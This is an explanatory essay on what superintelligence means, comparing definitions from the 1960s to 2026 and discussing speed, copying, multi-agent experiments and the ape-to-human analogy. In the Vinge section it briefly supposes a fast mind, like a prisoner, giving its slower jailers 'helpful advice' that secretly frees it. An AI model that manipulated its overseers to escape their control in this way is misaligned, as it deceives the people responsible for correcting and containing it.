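# Superintelligence: what greater-than-human intelligence means and how far beyond human ability it could reach

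## What "superintelligence" means and who it is compared with

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that far exceeds human beings across nearly all intellectual work, from mathematics and engineering to persuasion and planning. The idea dates from the 1960s. Most writers now use the term to mean an artificial system, or artificial superintelligence (ASI). They usually contrast it with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a typical person on most intellectual tasks. For decades, mainly philosophers, mathematicians and science-fiction writers discussed the idea. It has since become a business aim. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to co-found the company Safe Superintelligence, and Meta created its Superintelligence Labs in 2025.

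On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, MeriTalk reported in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order applies the new term to the same technologies that existing law counts as AI. This is a different use of the word, and it would probably include an ordinary spam filter.

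In the older sense, a definition of superintelligence has to specify which people the machine must outperform, at how many kinds of task, and by how much. Authors have mostly been explicit about the people and the tasks but vague about the margin.

### Definitions since the 1960s

Later writers most often start from a definition by the British statistician Irving John Good. His essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; many later authors date it to 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". By this definition, the machine must be far better than any person at whatever that person does best, including the best mathematician at mathematics and the best diplomat at diplomacy.

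Good used this definition to argue that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument uses only a small part of the definition, the part about machine design. It also has a gap, because it compares the machine with individual people. People design computers in large teams, over years, with the help of other computers, so a machine that far surpassed every individual engineer might still be worse at designing computers than the industry as a whole.

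*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, distinguishes two kinds of advantage a machine could have over humans. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like ours that thinks much faster. Vinge compared it to a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does. Given years of his own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set him free. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed, though Vinge admitted that he could not describe it precisely. He thought it doubtful that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would produce any human insight, but the result might be different if the mind were rewired first. He listed no tasks for either kind, but he thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind and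 that the strong kind was the better guide to the future.

Most later definitions of superintelligence resemble the philosopher Nick Bostrom's wording. Bostrom (1997) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and general wisdom among those fields, along with creativity in science. The definition appeared in a December 1997 version of *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), which made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, did not specify the hardware, which could be a network of computers or even a human brain with extra circuitry, and did not require consciousness. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, again used the best human brains as the comparison, describing a general intelligence that vastly outperforms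 them in every significant cognitive domain.

The definition in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* omits his earlier comparison with the best human brains. It requires only an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance across virtually every domain of interest. Read literally, this allows a comparison with ordinary people, though nothing in his earlier formulations suggests that he wanted to weaken the standard.

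The book also sorts superintelligences by where their advantage comes from. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any current mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent.

More recent definitions come from people who want to track progress toward such a system, or to prevent it. In *Levels of AGI* (2024), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind put superintelligence at the top of a five-level performance scale. A general system reaches that level when it outperforms every individual person. They set no minimum margin, so a system only slightly better at everything than the best person would qualify.

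In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The statement, signed by hundreds of public figures, describes superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. "All humans" could mean each person individually or everyone working together. A ban based on the first reading would cover much weaker systems than one based on the second.

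Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody should build a superintelligence with anything like present methods. They define a superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every problem of predicting or steering events, except problems on which people leave little room for improvement. The exception is needed because no machine could beat humans at every task. In noughts and crosses, for example, a competent adult can force a draw against any opponent, however capable.

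### From one typical person to a whole research field

The most demanding of these definitions comes from a second group at Google DeepMind. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses AGI for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI for one that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The system must beat the best result that a large, well-coordinated group drawn from the entire human population could achieve, whether through its best individual or a team of the ideal size. Committees can do worse than their best member, so this standard prevents a system from qualifying merely by outperforming a weak committee.

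One reason to compare a machine with a large group of people is that the machine may itself be a group. Software can be copied, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that a single ASI might consist of millions of instances working in parallel. It would be odd to compare that with one person, and tedious to decide where an individual system ends and a collective begins. They set the bar high enough to avoid that question.

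They draw no sharp line between AGI and ASI because they see intelligence as a continuum. Two members of the group, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, devised the measure behind this view, universal intelligence, which averages a system's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. Present systems exceed people in many respects and lag in others, so the first system to reach the median human level on most tasks will be superhuman on many of them. "Human-level AI" is a slightly misleading name because such a system is unlikely to resemble a typical person in its strengths and weaknesses.

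| Definition | Whom the machine must beat | At what | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Any individual, however clever | All intellectual activities | "Far" |
| Vinge, strong superhumanity | A human mind, even a speeded-up one | Not stated | A difference in kind |
| Bostrom, 1997 | The best human brains | Practically every field | "Much smarter" |
| Bostrom's 2014 book | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly" |
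| Morris and colleagues, top level | Every individual | A wide range of tasks | Any amount |
| Future of Life Institute | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significantly |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Any human | Almost all prediction and steering, where there is room to improve | Much |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Virtually all tasks | Reliably, and in a tenth of the time or less |

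The last column is the weakest because "far", "much" and "greatly" have no units. Two people could agree on every measurement of a machine and still disagree about whether it was far enough ahead. Genewein and colleagues give a number only for time, while the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines the margin in multiples of the human range, the distance between ordinary and best human performance.

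### Four hard cases

Chess engines are easy to classify. The best ones beat every living player by a wide margin but do nothing else, so they fail every definition that requires breadth. Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, for the same reason. It is harder to say how many gaps a system can have and still meet a definition that covers "practically every field". Bostrom's early definition helps somewhat because it names social skills and general wisdom. A machine that was brilliant at physics but hopeless with people would not have met it, even if skill in physics turned out to be more dangerous than social skill.

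A system at expert level in every field, but above it in none, would have a far wider range than any human. It would still not meet Good's definition, because some person would be better in each field, and it would not meet Bostrom's 1997 definition either. Genewein and colleagues say it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI, but they don't name it.

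The disagreement comes from how people combine the scores. Suppose there are a hundred fields, and each has a human specialist who scores 100 in it and 20 in each of the other ninety-nine. Each specialist then averages 20.8. A machine that scores 90 in every field has a much higher average than any specialist, yet it loses to a specialist in every field. The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on these exact values. Someone who cares about the frontier of physics will want the field-by-field comparison, but the average may be more useful to someone wondering what it would be like to negotiate with the machine or compete with it for a general manager's job.

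A large company is harder to classify. It far outperforms any individual at work that can be divided into parts, such as designing and certifying an airliner, which no engineer could do alone in a lifetime. It has little advantage when the work cannot be divided. Ten thousand employees play chess about as well as the best player among them, and the same is probably true of writing a sonnet. A company therefore fails on breadth, though less clearly than a chess engine does, and it may not be a single intellect.

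Outperforming the best individual can be a low bar. A machine slightly better than the best person in every field would qualify for the top level in *Levels of AGI*, but a single copy of it could still be worse than an aircraft manufacturer at building aircraft. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the machine with groups about the size of large corporations or entire specialised research fields.

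The fourth case, a human equipped with AI, can stand on either side of the comparison. Vinge put it on the machine's side, listing intimate links between computers and their users among the routes to superhuman intelligence. He thought that in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. Bostrom left room for a similar candidate, a brain with extra circuitry. But people with tools can also be the standard a machine has to beat. If they may use any tool, they may use the machine being tested. The pair can then do at least as well as the machine alone, provided the human does not interfere, so the machine can at best tie.

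### Why the human baseline stops at 2010

Genewein and colleagues describe a more general form of the same difficulty. Better technology, education and textbooks make people more capable, so the standard set by any definition relative to human performance rises over time. At the extreme, humans could match a superintelligence on any task by first building one and giving it the task. To rule this out, Genewein and colleagues fix both the size of the human effort and the tools available to it.

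An ASI must reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, using the technology and cultural artifacts (such as textbooks) that existed in 2010. It must also finish sooner, perhaps by a factor of ten or more.

At the low end, 10,000 experts working for ten years put in 100,000 person-years, while 90,000 experts would put in 900,000. If a working life lasts forty years, that is between 2,500 and 22,500 entire careers spent on one problem, and the machine has about a year to do better. Fitting the same human labour into one year would take 100,000 to 900,000 experts at once, and they would probably still fail because many steps in research depend on the results of earlier ones. The person-years measure only the human effort, and a machine that thought better could pass with far less thinking.

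Genewein and colleagues judge 2010 to be early enough that the experts could not use their decade to build an ASI and let it solve the problem. That year predates both AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, and AlphaGo, of 2016. But the experts would still have the chess programs of 2010, which were already stronger than any grandmaster, and ten years to improve them. So chess, the standard example of superhuman machine performance, could be one of the fields where an ASI would have the most trouble showing a clear lead over these experts.

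Nobody can run the comparison because the group is hypothetical, so its result has to be guessed. The record of a real research field over a decade gives a rough idea, but it understates what the group could do because real fields coordinate badly, and overstates it because they pick up new tools as they go. The time limit can also make a machine fail for reasons unrelated to its intelligence. If a question can be settled only by watching patients for five years, no machine will settle it in one. The benchmark works best for problems where thinking is the slow part.

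Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition that isn't tied to a date. Under it, a system is an ASI when it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans, so that people can add nothing. This standard would be higher than the 2010 benchmark, possibly much higher, because people who work with powerful AI may still contribute something long after the AI has overtaken any group from 2010. They decided against it, partly because their label for it, "human obsolescence", wrongly suggests that people would no longer be needed. Even if people could no longer add any cognitive work, they would still be needed to direct the machine's abilities toward results that people find worthwhile.

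## Superiority through speed and numbers

Two of Bostrom's three forms, speed superintelligence and collective superintelligence, would let a machine far outperform people without thinking any better than they do. Both are easier to measure than better thinking, because time can be measured in hours and workers can be counted. Turning extra speed or numbers into results is less straightforward.

### Clock rates and thinking speeds

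A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at two billion clock cycles a second or more. Dividing two billion by 200 gives electronic components a ten-millionfold speed advantage. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, repeats that figure and also says the components could signal to one another about two million times faster than neurons can. In 2009, Bostrom had put an artificial neuron's advantage at a factor of one million.

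None of these numbers is a ratio of thinking speeds. In one clock cycle, a processor core does a few elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, while a brain has billions of neurons working at once. A human brain has very roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other. If each synapse passes on one signal a second and a core handles one signal per cycle, a core running at two billion cycles a second needs 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours, to get through one second of brain activity, even though its clock is ten million times faster than a neuron.

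More hardware can make up the difference. On the same assumptions, 50,000 cores would match a person's speed if they could exchange signals quickly enough, and a larger machine could think faster. For a machine that imitates the brain neuron by neuron, the clock ratio is at best a rough upper limit on how much faster than a person it could think, because some steps in a thought have to wait for earlier ones however many cores are available. A machine with another design may need more or fewer steps per thought, which makes the ratio an even less reliable guide to its speed.

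The speed advantage also varies with the activity. Genewein and colleagues point out that today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can take in several books in seconds. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs nearly seven hours for a book of 100,000 words. If a model reads three such books in ten seconds, it is about 7,000 times faster than the person. Its advantage in writing is much smaller, because these models mostly produce text one fragment at a time.

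### A mind running 1,000 times faster

Suppose engineers built a human-like mind that ran 1,000 times faster than a person but was no cleverer. It could do a year of thinking in less than nine hours and a forty-year career's worth in about fifteen days. Andrew Wiles spent roughly seven years, mostly alone, on his proof of Fermat's last theorem. A mind with his abilities running at this speed could have done the same thinking in about two and a half days.

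To a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a human, the outside world would seem extremely slow. A colleague's ten-second question would seem to last almost three hours, and a bacterial culture that needs twelve hours to grow would seem to take 500 days. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a fast mind could cope by being very small or by living in a virtual world, where events can happen at a speed closer to its own. That would relieve boredom but wouldn't make the bacteria grow any faster.

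Such a mind would have an enormous lead over humans in any work that consists almost entirely of thinking, even if it never reached an idea that no human could.

### Why waiting limits the gain

Most projects also involve waiting. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl made an argument about parallel computers that applies to any job of which only a part gets faster. The resulting formula is known as Amdahl's law:

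overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that can be sped up, and s is the factor by which it speeds up.

If a ten-year research project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments, p is 0.9. Thinking 1,000 times faster cuts the nine years to a little over three days. The waiting still takes a year, so the project takes about a year and three days.

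| Speed of thinking | Time spent thinking | Time spent waiting | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (human) | 9 years | 1 year | 1 |
| 10 | 11 months | 1 year | 5.3 |
| 100 | 33 days | 1 year | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 days | 1 year | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 minutes | 1 year | 9.9999 |

The overall gain never reaches ten, because the denominator is always larger than 0.1. Increasing the speed-up in thinking from a hundredfold to a millionfold saves only about a month. On this project, speed alone would fall just short of the tenfold time advantage that Genewein and colleagues suggest for a superintelligence.

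The calculation assumes that the machine runs the same experiments in the same order as people would have, but a fast thinker has good reason to plan differently. It could spend the equivalent of a century, about five weeks of calendar time, working out which experiment would be the most informative. It could also run several experiments at once, or replace some with simulations. Once thinking is this fast, nearly all further gains come from spending less time waiting for results from the outside world. If better planning cut the waiting from a year to six months, the overall speed-up would rise from 9.9 to 19.6.

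Faster thinking would speed up research more in some fields than in others. Genewein and colleagues write that weather, living organisms, economies and societies, among other things, may be too complex to simulate precisely enough, so experiments on them would have to run in real time. They add that even researchers who work only on software would have to wait for increasingly large computing experiments to finish. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, predicts faster acceleration in mathematics, computer science and computational biology than in high-energy physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

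### What copying adds

Training a surgeon takes more than a decade and produces one surgeon, whereas a trained AI is a set of files. Genewein and colleagues note that its operators can copy the program together with everything in its memory, then pause, back up or restart each copy, or move it to a better computer. Each new copy starts work with all the knowledge of its predecessors, an advantage Bostrom had already pointed out in 2009.

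The copies can keep sharing what they learn. If one comes across a new kind of tax fraud, its records can help train all the others. Identical copies could even average their raw learning signals, the small adjustments each one makes to its internal settings after an experience. But Genewein and colleagues mention that studying a record of someone else's decisions isn't always enough to learn which actions caused which results, so a copy may still need practice of its own.

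Digital minds can also have far larger working memories than people, who can keep only a handful of items in mind. Human teams often have to divide a problem because no member can hold all of it. A group of AI systems could reserve division of labour for cases where it speeds up the work.

AI systems could also have an advantage in bandwidth, the rate at which minds can pass information to each other. Human organisations need layers of management partly because a director can listen to only a few people. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could talk to every employee, more or less literally. *Superintelligence 5* uses the theft of chewing gum from a Target store to show how slow present organisations are. The company reacts no faster than the employee who is standing there, and whatever extra intelligence it has went into its procedures months or years earlier. A whole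 organisation of AI systems might be able to think about the theft together while it was happening.

These advantages grow with computing power, but brains gain nothing comparable from it. High bandwidth may have a drawback, though. Genewein and colleagues cite an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people form deep, abstract models of the world because they can communicate so little of what they think. A machine that can transmit everything may never need such models, or may form very different ones. Training on human writing seems to pass on some human abstractions, but nobody knows whether that is enough.

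### How fast the number of copies could grow

Forethought estimates that the number of AI copies, at a given level of ability, that the available hardware can run could grow about 25-fold a year, a figure Genewein and colleagues also cite. The computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the amount of work a given computer can get out of them grows about tenfold, which together give the 25-fold figure. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year.

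Starting from 1,000 copies, 25-fold yearly growth would give 625,000 after two years and more than 15 million after three. The weakest part of this estimate is the tenfold yearly fall in cost, which is based largely on prices. In late 2022, using GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. By early 2025, a faster and better model cost about $0.04. But prices also fall when companies compete for customers. Looking at computing costs alone, Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the cost of a fixed amount of AI work falls fourfold a year. With investment growing 2.5-fold a year, the number of copies would then grow tenfold a year, from 1,000 to a million in three years.

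Even the lower rate, tenfold growth a year, is fast compared with how quickly research gets harder. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. An AI population would grow 18-fold in about 15 months at the lower rate, and in about 11 months at 25-fold growth a year. This comparison covers only the thinking part of research and assumes that the trends continue.

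Hardware owners would also have to want more copies. Forethought gets its 25-fold figure by assuming that all progress in training goes into making models run on less compute rather than making them smarter. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this underestimates the growth of AI research effort, because a smarter group will often achieve far more than a less capable group twice its size.

### Experiments on groups of AI agents

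A headcount measures only how much labour is available. Researchers have begun to test whether more labour produces better results by studying small groups of AI agents, which are language models that work through a task step by step with tools such as web search.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest of these tests. It compared single agents with four kinds of group on six benchmarks, in 260 configurations that all had the same tools, instructions and computing budget. A group with a central coordinator scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides well into separate parts. The gain was 9.2 per cent on web browsing, where agents can search in different directions. Every kind of group did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent on planning tasks in a game, where each step constrains the next.

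Adding agents also tended to lower performance once a single agent could complete more than about 45 per cent of a task set. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the overhead of coordination, which stays high while the room for improvement shrinks. The threshold is rough because their statistical model explains only 37 per cent of the variation in results, although the model correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87 per cent of held-out test cases.

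Because the budgets were equal, each agent in a group of five had only a fraction of the single agent's computing power. The experiment therefore shows when a group makes better use of a fixed budget, and it may understate what groups can do when hardware is added to run the additional members. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) analyzes the choice between one stronger agent and many weaker ones mathematically. In its theory, which option is better depends on how quickly a single agent improves with extra computing power near the given budget.

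Amdahl's law also applies to groups, with the number of agents in place of s. If half of a job has to happen in sequence, even an unlimited number of agents can only double its speed. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested this on teams of one to five agents. Each team had to complete 20 programming subtasks, which the experimenters had divided up in advance. Under Amdahl's law, five agents could work at most about 3.6 times as fast as one in the most divisible version, where 18 of the subtasks were independent, and about 1.2 times as fast in the least divisible version, where 16 depended on each other.

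Teams gained the most on the divisible version and almost nothing on the sequential one. Even on the divisible version, the typical speed-up was only about 2.2 times, significantly below what the law allows. The shortfall came mainly from the teams built on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. When Mieczkowski and colleagues let the agents choose their own subtasks, further problems appeared, including conflicting changes and time lost to communication.

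A group of agents may finish sooner than a single agent, and it may also get more answers right. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested 13 models in teams of up to 30 agents. On problems where one correct member is enough in principle, the chance that at least one agent had the right answer rose by 5 to 20 percentage points as teams grew, but letting the agents vote captured almost none of that gain.

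Suppose, for example, that a model answers a question correctly 30 per cent of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, and gives various other wrong answers the rest of the time. Among 30 copies, at least one will almost certainly be right, but the most common answer will probably be that particular wrong one, and adding more copies makes this more likely. Averaging numerical estimates has a similar limit, because it cancels random errors but not errors that all the copies share.

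Discussion helped more than voting. When agents could see other agents' answers and revise their own over several rounds, accuracy rose considerably, but having one peer helped nearly as much as having 29. Fortuna and Bertalanič also tested teams that mixed different families of models. These teams did better at rough numerical estimates, but they did not beat their strongest member on problems with a single right answer.

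*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes measuring this redundancy with a small pilot experiment that estimates how many agents in a larger team would contribute independent evidence. In some cases that number keeps growing with the team, and in others it cannot rise above a fixed limit. Li, Gu and Cai (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, found diminishing returns when agents based on the same model worked one after another. The best team size depended on the type of task, and teamwork helped only if the underlying model was capable enough.

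### Can a million average minds match one exceptional mind?

These teams are tiny compared with the populations in the growth estimates, so their results don't show what a million agents could do. The older debate about human genius offers some help. Forethought notes that in some fields exceptional researchers can be hundreds of times more productive than their peers. If research output simply added up, a million average researchers would still match 5,000 people who were each 200 times as productive. The case for exceptional minds therefore has to rest on work that many average researchers can't match by combining their output.

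In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, one reader argued that history supports this. The world has perhaps 1,000 or 10,000 times as many trained composers as in the eighteenth century, but it does not have 1,000 Mozarts. The reader also counted significant advances in science and technology, using four lists, and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably grew by about as much, so the total number of advances stayed flat.

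Other readers replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. One who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said the first experiments needed little more than a flake of it and a few wires, but within years getting a publishable result required stacking several flawless layers and placing wires at exact positions. Lists of great advances are also a poor measure of total output, because people judge an advance's significance against other work of its time. If extra scientists contributed nothing, cutting science back to its size in the 1700s would do no harm, which is hard to believe.

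The first reader blamed organisation, saying that scientists can't read, recognise or build on most of what other scientists produce. That explanation is more favourable to AI collectives than the historical record seems to be, because copies that share memories and read thousands of times faster than people might largely escape this limit. If the main cause is instead that problems get harder, the copies would face that difficulty just as people do.

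Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would not amount to a superintelligence. They also point to specialisation, which frees people for work they could not otherwise do. Einstein, for example, could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food.

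When a problem needs one good idea, the benefit of adding more minds depends on each mind's chance of finding it. If an average mind has a one-in-a-million chance, a million independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing the idea at least once. If the odds are one in a billion, the chance falls to 0.1 per cent, and if the idea is out of reach for an average mind, more attempts don't help at all. Somebody also has to recognise the right answer among a million candidates, which is easy for a mathematical proof that a computer can check and much harder for a theory of history or a business strategy.

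The attempts also have to be independent, and a million copies are less independent than a million people. A million people chosen at random would more likely than not include someone with one-in-a-million talent, whereas a million copies of an average mind would not, and they would tend to make the same mistakes. Different instructions and experiences could make the copies more varied, but Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group built from one model can benefit from diversity as human groups do.

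## The argument from apes and humans to minds beyond both

Some ideas may be too hard for a human-like mind, however fast it runs and however many copies of it work together. A quality superintelligence could understand them. *Superintelligence 5* describes it as a mind that can do intellectual work people can't do in practice, without necessarily being faster or better at the work they can do. Bostrom's 2014 book compares such human limitations to congenital amusia, a condition in which people think normally in most respects but can't recognise a simple tune. Every human may similarly lack certain talents without knowing what is missing.

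Nobody has met such a mind, so the case for it rests mainly on a comparison with other animals:

1. Humans differ from chimpanzees by a modest biological change.
2. That change opened whole fields of achievement to humans, such as mathematics and spaceflight.
3. Nothing marks the human brain as the end of the series.
4. So a comparable step beyond humans is possible.

The conclusion is only about what is possible, and the word "comparable" may be too strong. Even if minds better than ours can exist, the step from humans to them might make far fewer new things possible than the step from apes to humans did.

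### Three times as many neurons

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a chimpanzee brain has roughly 28 billion. In the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that does much of the planning and reasoning, humans have about 16 billion and chimpanzees perhaps seven billion. The two lineages split some six million years ago, or about 240,000 generations of 25 years each, and their brains still have the same main parts.

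Tripling a computer's hardware is a routine upgrade. But the number of neurons can't be the whole difference between apes and humans, because an African elephant has about 257 billion, three times as many as a person. Nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement. The arrangement of neurons matters too, and nobody knows how much evolution redesigned the brain in those six million years. If it changed only a little, engineers with a human-level system might need only small changes to go further. But if evolution had to find many separate improvements, the neuron counts understate how hard the step from apes to humans was.

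### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

This change seems to have opened new fields to humans, such as algebra, which no chimpanzee has done, but adult humans have also had years of teaching. To see what humans can do before most of that teaching, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but were still years away from school.

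Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 kinds of task. The physical tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing a tool that would work, involved space, quantities and causes. The social tasks tested how well participants learned from a demonstration, communicated, and understood what another individual could see or was trying to do.

| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
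|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Telling useful tools from useless ones | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

The children tied with the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and scored twice as high on the social ones. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led by about the same amount on both. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for living in a culture and learning from it, and that toddlers still reason about the physical world roughly as the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees did.

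Herrmann and colleagues also mentioned that the human speciality might instead be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions, because the children did better than the apes on the causal tasks that required a judgement before acting. Unlike the children, the apes had to deal with an experimenter from another species, though the researchers found no evidence in earlier studies that this made much difference.

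The subjects' ages are a bigger problem for conclusions about adults. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were two and a half, and human brains mature slowly. Humans could still have a large inborn advantage in physical reasoning that appears later, even though the children only tied with the chimpanzees. The experiment is good evidence that the social advantage comes first, but weaker evidence that it is the only one.

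### Did culture make the difference?

If the early human advantage is mostly a talent for learning from others, most of what humans have achieved may come from knowledge passed down through generations. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, a member of Herrmann's team, has long argued that human culture is cumulative, with each generation keeping most of what it inherits and adding some improvements. Seed and Tomasello (2010) write that the skills unique to humans probably evolved only recently, as people developed a cultural way of life. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, likewise tie human achievement to the huge communities of knowledge that language makes possible.

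The historical record fits this explanation well. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and writing about 5,000, so for more than 98 per cent of its existence the species could not read, write or do written arithmetic. If a better brain had been enough to develop mathematics, it is hard to see why doing so took so long.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the case in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) partly through stories of stranded explorers. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies in the Australian interior and tried to live on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate. Nardoo is toxic and gives little nourishment unless it is prepared properly, and the two men couldn't work out the preparation by intelligence alone. Both died in a place where people with the same kind of brain had lived for thousands of years.

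Bostrom replies that even small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have many highly developed, distinctively human abilities, such as complex language, planning and abstract reasoning. He adds that chimpanzees and dolphins don't reach the same level even after intensive training by people, and neither do ants, which live in large, well-organised societies. He concludes that humans owe much of their success to particular features of their brains.

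Hunter-gatherers are weaker evidence than trained animals for a difference in the brain itself. Even an isolated band of fifty people has a language, tools and stories that took its ancestors many generations to develop. Henrich has argued that isolation led Tasmania's few thousand inhabitants to gradually lose some of their more complex tools after rising seas cut them off from the mainland, because they had too few skilled people to learn from. Archaeologists dispute this account. Trained chimpanzees, by contrast, have a human culture all around them and absorb little of it, so something in the human brain must make the difference.

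Both explanations can therefore be partly right. A biological change made humans much better at learning from each other, and the accumulated results of that learning account for most of the remaining difference. The premise about new fields of achievement still holds, with the qualification that people took hundreds of thousands of years to reach the fields this change made possible.

The two explanations have different consequences for machines. If individual brainpower accounts for most of the human advantage over apes, a better-designed machine might, soon after its builders switched it on, do things on its own that no human could. The analogy with apes would then apply quite directly.

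If culture explains most of the human advantage over apes, a cleverer machine might at first resemble an early human, with great potential but few achievements. Its lead would depend on how quickly it could build up knowledge beyond what it took from people. Copying could make machines very good at this, but most of that advantage comes from speed and numbers, so it is weaker evidence for a qualitatively better mind. It is also unclear whether there is a second threshold, since becoming good enough at learning from others to accumulate knowledge may happen only once.

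### Is the human brain near a limit?

The human brain probably stopped evolving to be larger for reasons that have little to do with any limit on thought. It makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest, and a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Natural selection would have favoured a larger brain only if it helped people find enough extra food and raise enough surviving children to make up for these disadvantages. Birth doesn't limit the size of a machine, and its operators can buy more electricity.

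The brain also did not evolve to do science. In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky writes that humans are adapted to hunt deer and then argue cleverly for a larger share of the meat. He points out that a person needs full concentration, with trillions of synapses firing, to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. Since the brain is so badly suited to arithmetic, it is unlikely to be the best possible organ for physics.

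Bostrom suggests in his book that humans are probably the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilisation, because they were the first to do it. Homo sapiens took some 300,000 years to get there, but this hardly weakens the argument, since that is only about 5 per cent of the time since the split from chimpanzees.

These arguments make it unlikely that human intelligence happens to be the highest possible, but they don't show how much more intelligent a mind could be.

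The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tried to show how machines would get past the human level. He distinguishes AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average human, from AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. His argument for getting from one to the other has three steps:

1. If there is AI, an extendible method will have produced it, meaning one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems.
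2. People will soon be able to improve that method.
3. Improving it will produce AI+.

The last two steps follow from what "extendible" means, so the argument depends on the first. Chalmers gives two examples of methods that might not be extendible. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain neuron by neuron could also reach the human level and go no further, because once the copy is accurate, more accuracy won't make it smarter. He expects programming and machine learning to be extendible, because people can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm. Even a simulated brain might help researchers find an extendible method.

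An opponent could reply that humans are already as intelligent as anything can be, that no easy path leads from minds like ours to better ones, or that people can create minds as good as their own but no better. Chalmers finds none of these objections very plausible in advance, and the first does require an odd coincidence, that the limit of intelligence falls at the human level. The second is more serious for systems that learn by imitating people, because there is less to imitate near the top of the human range, and far less work by Einstein than ordinary writing.

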